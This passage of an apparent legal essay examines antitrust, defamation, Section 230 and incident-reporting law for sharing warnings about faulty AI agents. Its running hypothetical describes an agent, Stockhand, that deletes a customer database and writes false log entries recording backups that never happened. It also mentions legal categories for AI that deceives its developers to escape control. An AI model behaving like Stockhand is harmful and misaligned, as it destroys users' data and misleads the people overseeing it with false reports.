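Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify attempts to distil their models. They had not discussed how to counter these attempts. Employees of leading developers have also said in private that their companies' lawyers discourage cooperation. Most of this evidence comes from companies that would benefit from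 legal protection, and Just Security's two contributors aren't neutral either, since their institute advised on a bill to provide it. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating, but the risk of triple damages is an obvious reason for the companies' lawyers to be cautious.

### Four ways to reduce the risk

Felstead discusses four reforms, two of which need Congress. In the first, Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already requires courts to judge joint research under a contract by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government also pay actual damages instead of triple damages if they lose, so they would owe $200,000 rather than $600,000. The Act covers the exchange and analysis of research information, which might include technical findings about a model. It excludes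 agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of the members' products, so a promise by cloud companies to stop offering Tessamine 2 would not be protected. Felstead would add a narrow exception to this exclusion for temporary safety pauses. Just Security's contributors doubt that the Act would help much, because engineers who discover a problem may need to call another company before anyone can draft a contract.

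The other legislative route, which Felstead favours, is a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who meet its conditions from liability. It would copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about computer attacks without violating antitrust law.

The government could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. One of the "safety zones" in its 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors covered most arrangements whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The forty wholesalers would easily have qualified, but the leading AI developers probably would not. The government withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department have since asked the public what should replace them, with comments due by April 24, 2026. The agencies did not mention AI safety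 in their request, but they did ask about information and data sharing, and several groups used their comments to ask for guidance on AI.

Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to state its intentions. A favourable answer describes only its present intentions. An association that wanted to share reports could reasonably ask for a letter before it started operating, but it could hardly request one for every incident, because the process often takes months.

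### Is ordinary sharing already lawful?

Some antitrust lawyers think the companies are exaggerating the problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave frontier developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One respondent said that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and did not want agencies to weigh other kinds of benefits against harm to competition.

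The Chamber asked about agreements to slow down, which are much harder to defend than sharing reports. If experts see no need for an exemption for those agreements, a findings exchange needs one even less. The *Cement* decision supports this conclusion, as does a 2014 cybersecurity statement by the Justice Department and the FTC, which said that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate information sharing.

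The best reply is that this statement was not enough, because it could not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, and Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption the next year. The exemption may not have changed much of what was lawful, as Just Security's contributors admit, but it made lawyers more comfortable. A similar statement about AI reports would probably give wholesalers most of what they need. Companies as large as Google and Microsoft attract far more lawsuits and might reasonably want a statute.

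### The bill on AI security risks

Congress has been considering such a statute. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta offered a version as an amendment to a House bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). On July 23, members of both parties introduced a separate bill in each chamber. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first told the Justice Department what the risk was and what they planned to restrict.

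To qualify for either exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had any other purpose. It would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what it received. A wholesaler that used the report on Stockhand to negotiate a discount from Pellow & Dray would therefore lose its protection. The government could still get a court to stop an agreement by showing that the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

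The bill covers six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A tile company's customer database is not critical infrastructure, so Stockhand's deletion of it would probably fall outside the bill. Another of the six risks is that an AI system will substantially reduce people's ability to monitor or control it, including through deceptive activity. Wexcombe could argue that the false log entries, which recorded backups that never took place, fit this category, though a court might limit it to more serious conduct.

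The two exemptions would treat an exclusion list differently. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a one-page summary, lists boycotts as conduct that would remain illegal. But the bill's clause on boycotting applies only to the exemption for sharing, not to the exemption for agreements to limit the use of AI. A group of developers could notify the Justice Department that they would all stop using a rival's dangerous model and argue that the second exemption protected them. The sponsors don't seem to have intended this, and the developers would still have to prove that winning the rival's customers was no real part of their purpose. If Congress wants to keep boycotts illegal, it should extend the clause to both exemptions.

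Neither bill seems to have passed. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. The cybersecurity law that served as the model has been temporarily extended until December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Industry groups want Congress to renew it until 2035.

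The exemption has also become linked to calls by the heads of rival AI companies to slow development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a subscribers' antitrust suit, which reached court in September and accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying customers. The plaintiffs argue that the leaders' calls amount to an unlawful agreement and that governments should set any binding safety rules, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*. They have not yet proved their claims in court.

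The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, judging by the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". These critics object to the largest companies agreeing to do less, which has little in common with forty wholesalers warning each other about a deleted database. But the July bill would cover both slowdowns and information sharing, so opposition to slowdowns could also delay protection for information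 sharing.

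## Can the company behind a listed system sue?

Competition law limits what the members of a list may agree to do. Even without an agreement, a company that loses customers over a false statement in an entry can often sue whoever made it. Stockhand can't sue, but Pellow & Dray and Tessamine Labs might. They could claim that the entry defamed them, contained false statements about a product, or interfered with their dealings with customers.

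### What the company would have to prove

Defamation law protects the reputation of people and companies. The statement "Stockhand 1.4 deleted a customer database" mainly criticises software, but "Pellow & Dray sell an agent that they know fakes its backups" accuses the firm of dishonesty. If that accusation was false, the firm could sue for defamation. In the US, Pellow & Dray would generally have to show that Wexcombe Tiles made a false statement of fact about them to somebody else and was at least careless about the truth.

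England makes it harder for companies to sue. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A for-profit business must also show that this harm has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Suppose Pellow & Dray have 50 English customers, each paying £1,800 a year. If one leaves because of the entry, they lose 2% of their £90,000 income, which is hard to call serious. If 20 leave, they lose £36,000 and have a much better case. Tessamine Labs might hardly notice losing the same 20 customers. If the entry named Jonas Dray, he could sue as an individual without proving financial loss, though he would still have to show serious harm to his reputation.

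A company can also sue over false statements about its products. This claim is called trade libel or product disparagement in the United States and malicious falsehood in England. The company must prove that the statement was false and that the speaker acted with malice, which usually means knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true. If Wexcombe honestly misread the server log, this claim would probably fail, even if Pellow & Dray lost a lot of business.

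American courts also generally require proof of specific financial losses, for example by naming customers who left. English law relaxes this rule for written statements that are likely to cause financial loss. But in *George v Cannell* (2024), a case about false statements to a recruiter's client and new employer, the UK Supreme Court held that a claimant who relies on the relaxed rule and has lost no money can recover only nominal damages.

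The rules on interference depend on whether a customer broke a contract. *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Clifton, Baker and Bumatay, 2023), a federal appeal ruling, sets out New York's version. For interference with a contract, the company must show that the defendant knew about a valid contract, intentionally got the customer to break it without justification, and caused a loss. A wholesaler that cancels a monthly subscription after reading Wexcombe's report hasn't broken a contract. Interference with a business relationship doesn't require a broken contract, but the defendant must have acted solely out of malice or used dishonest, unfair or improper means. An honest report wouldn't normally meet that test, but inventing a second deletion to frighten customers away would. English law similarly requires either a broken contract or unlawful means.

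### Truth, opinion and a common interest

Truth is a defence to defamation, and a true statement can't be a malicious falsehood. In an English defamation case, Wexcombe would have to prove that its statement was substantially true. In the US, the company suing usually has to prove that the statement was false, at least if it concerned a matter of public interest. Getting the hour of the deletion wrong would not matter in either country.

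Opinions have some protection too. English law provides a defence if a reader can recognise the statement as an opinion and see roughly what it is based on, and if an honest person could have held that opinion on the facts that existed at the time. The defence fails if Wexcombe did not hold the opinion. American law also protects opinions, but adding "in my opinion" to an accusation does not make it safe, because "In my opinion, Dray is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows of a lie.

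If Wexcombe makes an honest mistake, its best defense is probably the common-interest privilege. This covers statements made in good faith to people who share a legitimate interest in the subject, even if the statements turn out to be false. Wholesalers who use Stockhand have such an interest in hearing that it deletes databases. Carelessness usually does not forfeit the privilege, but Wexcombe would lose it if it knew that its report was false, did not care whether it was true, or wrote it mainly out of spite or to get a discount. In the US, it could also lose the privilege by sending the report to people who had no use for it or by adding irrelevant accusations.

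Two cases about credit reports suggest that it matters who runs the exchange. In *Macintosh v Dun* (1908), an Australian case, judges in London refused the privilege to an agency that sold reports on traders for profit. In *London Association for Protection of Trade v Greenlands* (1916), the House of Lords allowed it for a report that the secretary of a non-profit traders' association obtained for a member who had asked for it. Most American states protect commercial agencies as well, and an English judge today might be less hostile to a business that sells reports. The wholesalers' association would still have the easier argument, especially if it answered members' questions instead of emailing everyone.

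The U.S. Supreme Court case *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) shows how expensive a careless report can be. In 1976, Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting agency, wrongly told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont contractor, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student the agency paid to read court filings had mistaken a former Greenmoss employee's bankruptcy for the company's own. The agency sent a correction about a week later but refused to tell Greenmoss who had received the report. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

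The Supreme Court let the award stand. It held that when a false statement concerns a purely private matter, the Constitution allows such damages without proof that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. The lead opinion relied on the report's private subject and its small audience, who had promised not to pass it on. MTSU's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc*, a university encyclopaedia entry, misleadingly attributes the result to the agency not being part of the media. Most of the justices rejected a distinction between the media and other speakers.

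Sharing a report only among members helps the wholesalers claim the common-interest privilege, but it also makes the report look like a private matter, which has less constitutional protection. Confidential sharing still seems safer on balance, because the privilege can cover a careless mistake, while a company can often recover its actual losses from someone who carelessly publishes a false warning to the public.

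### Section 230 and the security companies

Security software has long flagged other companies' programs as dangerous and blocked them, much as KYA can block an AI agent. The resulting lawsuits are the closest precedents for a list of AI systems. Many depend on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects online services in two relevant ways.

US law does not treat someone who provides or uses an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else supplied. If the association posted Wexcombe's report on its website, Pellow & Dray could sue Wexcombe over the words but probably not the association. This protection would not cover anything the association added, such as its own statement that Stockhand was deceptive. English law gives website operators a narrower defence, which they can lose by mishandling a complaint about an anonymous post.

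Section 230 also protects companies that supply the technical means to block material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer and Fisher, 2009), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied this to security software. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified the program as adware and blocked it. Zango sued for trade libel and interference, among other things. It complained that Kaspersky's warnings kept returning even after users chose to skip them, while other security companies let users ignore such warnings.

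Kaspersky won without having to prove that Zango's program was harmful. It qualified for protection because it supplied filtering software and gave its customers access to a server with updated definitions of malicious programs. A program that checked an online list before letting Stockhand run might qualify in the same way, but a list that the association emailed to members would not be a blocking tool. Zango had failed to argue in time that its software wasn't "objectionable", so the court did not decide how much freedom a company has to apply that label. Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company might use the protection to block others for anticompetitive reasons.

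The court faced that problem in a dispute between two sellers of security software, Enigma and Malwarebytes. For eight years, neither had flagged the other's products. On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began labelling two of Enigma's programs as threats and "potentially unwanted programs". Enigma called the new criteria a pretext and said Malwarebytes was retaliating for a related lawsuit. Malwarebytes replied that the programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into buying them.

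In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019), the court held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. Schroeder wrote that Congress wanted to encourage better filters, not to let software companies "drive each other out of business". Rawlinson dissented because nothing in the statute makes an exception for competitors. The majority's reading serves the law's purpose better, but it meant that Enigma only had to allege a bad motive to keep the case going at that stage.

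The exception didn't help Asurvio, which sold software that updated the drivers connecting a computer to its devices and didn't compete with Malwarebytes. A California judge dismissed its suit against Malwarebytes in 2020. The forty wholesalers are in a similar position to Malwarebytes, since they buy stock agents and don't sell them. But if sellers of rival agents helped to run the blocking program, Pellow & Dray could make much the same allegations as Enigma.

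### Is "malicious" a fact?

Even after Malwarebytes lost the protection of Section 230, Enigma had to show that the labels were statements of fact, not opinions, to win. Its main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. Such a claim requires a false statement of fact in commercial advertising that is likely to deceive a substantial part of its audience and influence what they buy. The statement must also enter interstate commerce and cause, or be likely to cause, injury.

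In the 2023 ruling, the court found "potentially unwanted" too vague to be a fact. But Clifton, writing for the majority, concluded that "malicious" and "threat" could be factual when a security company applied them to a particular program. Customers would take them to mean malware, or software designed to damage a computer or get into it without permission, and an expert could check whether a program fitted that description. *The fact/opinion divide* (2023) points out that courts seem more willing to find facts in criticism of a rival than in a company's praise of itself.

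Bumatay dissented, arguing that threats come in degrees and that no clear line separates programs that are threats from those that aren't. He worried that security companies would become liable whenever a judge disagreed with their classifications. His argument has some merit, because "threat" can describe anything from a virus to an annoying pop-up. But that is a reason for security companies to describe what a program does instead of just calling it a threat, and users would probably find the description more helpful.

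Malwarebytes then argued that its labels weren't advertisements and that it had published its criteria. In June 2024, nearly eight years after the case began, Davila refused to dismiss it (*Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, 2024). The labels allegedly appeared during a free trial, next to an "Upgrade Now" button. As *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024) explains, the published criteria didn't settle the matter because Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints, some from people who took the labels to mean that its products were malware. An association that labels agents "BLOCK" therefore can't rely on a definition that few readers will look up.

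In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that most security companies will stop flagging each other's products, even when the products deserve it. He may be right, but the ruling would affect the wholesalers less. Wexcombe sells tiles, so its warning about Stockhand is hard to describe as an advertisement. If a rival of Pellow & Dray published the same warning beside an offer of its own agent, the false-advertising claim would be much stronger.

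A more recent ruling could make even a good Section 230 defence expensive. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media in ways that harm young people. On August 10, 2026, the same appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026). A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 therefore can't appeal immediately and may have to go through a trial first. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that the law's main benefit was a quick escape from weak cases. He somewhat overstates the loss, because trial judges can still dismiss such cases at the start, but a small association might not be able to afford a trial if a judge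 wrongly let the case proceed.

### From $11.7 million to $3

Spamhaus, a British non-profit, publishes a list of internet addresses that it links to senders of unwanted bulk email. Internet providers use the list to block messages, but Spamhaus does not block anything itself. It listed e360, a marketing company in Illinois, which sued in 2006 for defamation and interference. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, and the judge awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a statement from its owner, David Linhardt.

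An appeals court upheld the finding of liability but told the judge to examine the losses properly. In 2010 he reduced the award to $27,002. *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011) then cut it to $3, one dollar for each claim. Linhardt had repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and e360 had raised its estimate of the losses to $135 million late in the case and added sixteen new witnesses, whom the judge excluded. The judge had based $27,000 of his award on lost revenue, but e360 needed to prove lost profit.

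The small award shows how hard it can be to prove a loss from a list that other companies use independently. It isn't evidence that Spamhaus listed e360 correctly, because no court tested the listing. To prove its own loss, Pellow & Dray would have to connect each lost customer to the entry and subtract the costs it saved by not serving them. If 20 customers paid a total of $36,000 a year and cost $21,000 to serve, the lost profit would be $15,000 a year, which might not cover the legal fees.

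### Three ways to word the entry

Wexcombe could describe the same event in several ways, with different legal risks.

| Wording | Fact or opinion? | What would support it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stockhand 1.4 deleted a database on March 3" | Fact | The hosting company's server log | Leaving out something that changes the meaning |
| "Stockhand is deceptive" | Possibly fact | Evidence of whatever readers take "deceptive" to mean | An accusation that Wexcombe can't prove |
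| "Stockhand should not be used" | Usually opinion | The facts behind the advice | Readers may assume that Wexcombe knows of worse facts |

The first wording is the safest, because it can be checked against the server log. It could still mislead if the office manager had told Stockhand to delete everything and the entry left that out. The entry should therefore include the instruction to merge duplicates.

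"Deceptive" could mean that the agent's log was false, that the agent was trying to mislead someone, or that Pellow & Dray had designed it to mislead. Wexcombe can prove only the first. The last accuses the firm, so it could turn a complaint about software into a defamation case. The word would be even riskier if a security company used it, because its customers would expect it to have investigated. Wexcombe could avoid the problem by writing, "The agent logged a backup, but the server contains no backup."

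"Should not be used" is advice, and a log can't prove it true or false. The 2023 *Enigma* ruling mentions an earlier case in which the same court treated a five-star rating of nutritional supplements as opinion but a certification as a possible statement of fact. A low score for Stockhand would probably be opinion too, while "failed our deletion test" would be a statement of fact. The advice is safest when it follows an accurate account of the event, so that readers can judge the advice for themselves. But "should not be used", the wording that is hardest to attack as false, is also the most likely to look like a call for a group boycott.

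### Logs as evidence

The hosting company's log is better evidence than Wexcombe's memory, and far better than the agent's false log. The hosting company also has little reason to favour either side. American courts can accept such records with a written certificate from someone qualified to explain how the system produced them. English courts normally presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. That presumption can be dangerous, as it was when the British Post Office used accounts from its faulty Horizon software to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. Wexcombe should therefore also keep the database's records and any surviving older backups, so that an expert can check the log against them.

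Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including ones that hurt the other side's case. Pellow & Dray could ask for the office manager's prompts, the permissions she gave Stockhand and the messages in which Wexcombe discussed its report. A message reading "let's finish them off" could help prove malice, even if the log proved that the deletion happened. Courts can order companies to produce AI logs in bulk. In November 2025, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

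A company that sued could also obtain the association's files, and members of SAFE, which has no safe harbour, would face the same problem. In the Spamhaus case, e360 asked for the names of the people who had decided to list it, but didn't get them, partly because it had asked too late. Hamilton also noted that the names mainly concerned liability, which the default had already settled. If Spamhaus had defended the case, the names could have been important evidence, so the association should not promise its informants complete anonymity. English courts can also order someone who is not being sued to identify an alleged wrongdoer.

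Deleting the logs would be risky. A company that expects a lawsuit must normally suspend routine deletion, such as a rule that erases logs after 30 days. If it destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, an American judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, or even decide the case against the company.

Pellow & Dray would also have to hand over their own records, which might discourage them from suing. Wexcombe could ask how often Stockhand had deleted other customers' data and what the two owners had known about it. If the records showed four earlier deletions, Wexcombe would have better evidence than it had when it wrote the entry.

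## What changes when a public body keeps the list?

A legislature can remove much of the risk that Wexcombe Tiles would take by warning other wholesalers about Stockhand. It can order companies to report, protect those who report honestly, decide who may read the reports and let the listed firm answer them. The UK ban on blacklists already exempts lists that the law requires or authorises. The United States goes further with doctors by requiring hospitals to report certain disciplinary decisions to a federal database and to check it before they let a doctor treat patients.

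### The National Practitioner Data Bank

In the early 1980s, an American doctor who lost his position at one hospital could move to another state and say nothing about it. The hospital had good reasons to keep quiet too. He might sue over a bad reference, and if the doctors who had reviewed his work competed with him, he might sue them under antitrust law.

Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, did sue. He had turned down a partnership in a local clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in a review of his work that could have ended his right to practise at the town's only hospital. Patrick said they wanted to get rid of a competitor. A jury agreed and awarded him about $650,000 under antitrust law, which the judge tripled. An appeals court overturned the award, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Rivals can abuse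 this kind of review, but the prospect of triple damages discourages honest doctors from reviewing a dangerous colleague.

Congress had passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, while Patrick's case was still in the courts. The Act protects reviewers from most claims for damages, including antitrust claims, if they reasonably believe they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to find out the facts, and give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing. No statute protected the dress designers of the 1930s, who had also held hearings.

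The Act also created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened on September 1, 1990, according to one of its older official guides. Under the federal rule copied in vLex's *National Practitioner Data Bank*, licensing boards report revocations, suspensions and reprimands, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals report action against a doctor's clinical privileges (the right to treat patients there). They have to report a restriction only if it lasts more than 30 days, but they must also report a doctor who resigns to escape an investigation.

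Most of these reports therefore follow a formal decision. Malpractice payments are less reliable evidence, because an insurer may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial. Under the Act, readers should not presume malpractice from a payment.

Hospitals have to check the data bank when a doctor applies for clinical privileges and every two years afterwards, according to Credenza Health's *Using the National Practitioner Data Bank*. If a hospital doesn't check and a patient later sues, the court will presume the hospital knew what the data bank contained. Licensing boards and some other health organisations may also search it, and doctors may look up their own records, but patients can't look up a doctor by name.

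Hospitals must contribute to the data bank and consult it, but they don't have to reject a doctor because of a report. The data bank's guide advises them to consider a report along with other information about the doctor. The data bank is therefore a compulsory findings exchange. The forty wholesalers could impose similar duties within their own group, but only a legislature could impose them on every wholesaler in the country.

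### A doctor's reply

When a report arrives, the data bank stores it exactly as the hospital wrote it and notifies the doctor, according to a guide from the NPDB (2001). The hospital remains responsible for its accuracy. The doctor can add a statement or formally dispute the report. The data bank then notifies every organisation that received the report in the previous three years, according to MDedge. The doctor must first try to settle the dispute with the hospital. If the hospital refuses to change the report, or 60 days pass without a solution, the doctor can ask the US health secretary to review it. The report stays in the data bank in the meantime.

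According to the NPDB's current guide, the reviewers can decide only whether the hospital followed the reporting rules and whether the report accurately describes what the hospital did and why. They can't decide whether the hospital was right. Suppose a hospital suspends a surgeon over an operation that a colleague performed. If the report accurately states the hospital's decision and its mistaken reason, the reviewers will probably leave it alone. The surgeon would have to challenge the decision at the hospital's own hearing or in court. Keesha Goode had a similar problem when she disputed her entry with LexisNexis, but she had no comparable hearing before the entry was added.

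The Act also protects anyone who makes a report, unless they know that it is false. Relias Media's *National Practioner Data Bank* describes a defamation case that a doctor lost on this ground. The court held that a judge should end such a case before trial unless a jury could find from the evidence that the report was false and that the hospital knew it. This protection is somewhat stronger than the common-interest privilege, which Wexcombe would lose if it didn't care whether its report was true. A similar law for AI systems would protect Wexcombe if it misread the server log, but not if it invented a second deletion.

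### Why so many hospitals reported nothing

Even with this protection, hospitals have reported far less than Congress expected. The health department's inspector general found in 1995 that about three-quarters of hospitals had reported no actions against doctors in the data bank's first three years or so. In 2009 Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that nearly half had never reported one after 17 years. Before the data bank opened, the government expected about 5,000 hospital reports a year, but the average was about 650.

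It is hard to believe that half the country's hospitals had nothing to report in 17 years, though the forecast may have been too high and a small hospital can go years without disciplining anyone. Public Citizen also described hospitals that kept suspensions to 30 days or less so that they didn't have to report them. Insurers could keep a payment from being reported under a doctor's name if the patient agreed to drop the doctor from the lawsuit and settle with the hospital alone.

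A law on AI systems could easily produce the same behaviour. If wholesalers had to report any agent they removed for more than 30 days, Wexcombe could suspend Stockhand for 29 days and then let the contract run out. It would be better to require a report after a defined event, such as the deletion of a customer database, because a company can't change the event afterwards to avoid reporting it. Legislators would still need a way to detect companies that hid such events. A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose the Act's protection for its reviews for three years, but that threat has evidently not been enough to make hospitals report.

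### Naming a product before the facts are settled

The data bank keeps its reports from the public, so patients can't use them to choose a doctor. Regulators of consumer products have a harder choice, because the public most needs their warnings, and a mistaken warning can ruin a manufacturer.

Under section 6(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must normally give a manufacturer at least 15 days to comment before it publishes information that identifies the company. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair. If the Commission decides to publish over the company's objection, it must give another five days' notice, and the company can ask a court to block publication. The Commission can shorten these periods when public health and safety require it. The rules are stricter for hazards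 that a company reports itself. The Commission usually can't disclose such a report unless the company agrees, the two sides settle on a remedy, the Commission starts a case, or it finds that public safety requires disclosure.

The delay can be dangerous. On April 5, 2019, the Commission and Fisher-Price warned parents about ten deaths in the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. Three days later, Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths. The magazine had the figures only because the Commission had accidentally sent it data without removing the manufacturers' names. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that week. Some parents would presumably have stopped using the sleeper earlier if they had known what the Commission and the company knew.

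Congress had already created a faster channel in 2008. Consumers, doctors and public agencies can report harm from a product on SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011, and section 6(b) does not apply to the publication of those reports. The Commission aims to send each report to the manufacturer within five business days, and normally publishes it ten business days after that. The manufacturer can have its comments published beside the report. It can also argue that the report is materially inaccurate, which can delay publication by another five days. The Commission doesn't publish the reporter's name, and it warns readers on the site that it does not guarantee the reports' accuracy.

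Stockhand is business software, so neither rule would apply to it, but SaferProducts.gov would be a reasonable model for a public register of AI incidents. The register would publish Wexcombe's report about three weeks after Wexcombe submitted it, with Pellow & Dray's reply beside it. Wexcombe would have to give the register its name, which would also discourage false reports from rivals.

Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers, was the first company to challenge a report on the site, and it sued in 2011. A local government agency had linked its product to a baby's death, and the company argued that the report was inaccurate. A federal judge in Maryland agreed and barred the Commission from publishing it. He also let the company sue as "Company Doe" and sealed much of the case, so the public could not check his reasons. Consumer groups appealed against the secrecy, and in *Company Doe v. Public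 Citizen* (2014) a federal appeals court held that the public had a constitutional right to see the court records and that the company could not keep its name secret.

The outcome seems about right, because Ergobaby kept an inaccurate report out of an official database but had to defend its position in public. The appeal concerned only secrecy, since the Commission had dropped its own appeal on the report. If Pellow & Dray took a public register to court, they might likewise win, but many more people would hear about the deleted database.

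### Incident reports under AI law

Lawmakers have started to require reports about AI systems too, mostly for much worse events than a deleted customer database. The European Union's AI Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models.

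| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The provider, usually the company that sells the system | The model's developer | The model's developer |
| Which events | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws on fundamental rights | Serious incidents | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls |
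| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | A national regulator, which tells the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Start | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

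Stockhand would probably fall outside all three sets of rules. Merging a tile company's customer records isn't a high-risk use, and nobody was hurt. Claude Mythos Preview's commands on the university server also seem to fall outside California's rules, because they injured nobody and Anthropic has not described any attempt to deceive the company. The voluntary SAFE scheme, still in draft, would cover that case, so it reaches further than the law here.

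Other developers learn very little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary every year. A developer might therefore learn many months later that some company had lost control of a model, but not which company or how it happened. In the EU, regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Act doesn't require them to send incident reports to a developer's competitors.

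*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued for incident reporting before California passed its law. It said that even perfect safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, and that reports would show regulators where to use their existing powers and where they need new ones. The secrecy suits that purpose fairly well, since a regulator can act on a report that nobody else sees. Secret reports are less useful to a developer that wants to avoid repeating another company's mistake.

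A company may also worry about what a state will do with its report. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the break-in at Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. SB 53 includes no guarantee that the state won't use a report against the company that sent it.

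European regulators will also be able to remove a high-risk system from use. If a national regulator finds that a system breaks the rules or endangers people, it can order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall the system, usually within 15 working days. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the regulator decides, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. If the provider fails to act, the regulator can ban the system in its own country and notify the others. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, every member state must restrict the system too. The Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw it.

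One regulator's finding can therefore shut a product out of 27 countries. Forty competitors who agreed to do that would face serious trouble under competition law. A regulator can do it, but has to investigate, give reasons and defend its decision in court. A public EU database will also show whether a high-risk system is still on the market or has been recalled, though policing and border control systems will be listed in a non-public section. Other developers might therefore learn that a regulator removed a system but never see the incident report behind the decision.

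### Contractor debarment and Anthropic

The US government keeps a public exclusion list. An agency can bar a company from federal contracts ("debar" it) for reasons such as fraud, bribery or a serious failure to perform a contract. Every other agency must then normally refuse to give the company contracts too.

Suppose Pellow & Dray sold Stockhand to a federal agency, which then proposed to debar them. The agency would have to give them its reasons and 30 days to respond. If they disputed important facts, they would usually get a hearing, and the agency would have to show that its version was more likely than not to be true. They could also point out that they had fixed the agent, because debarment is supposed to protect the government, not punish the contractor. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years. But they could not win new contracts while the proposal was pending, so even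 this fairly careful procedure does some damage before the firm can reply.

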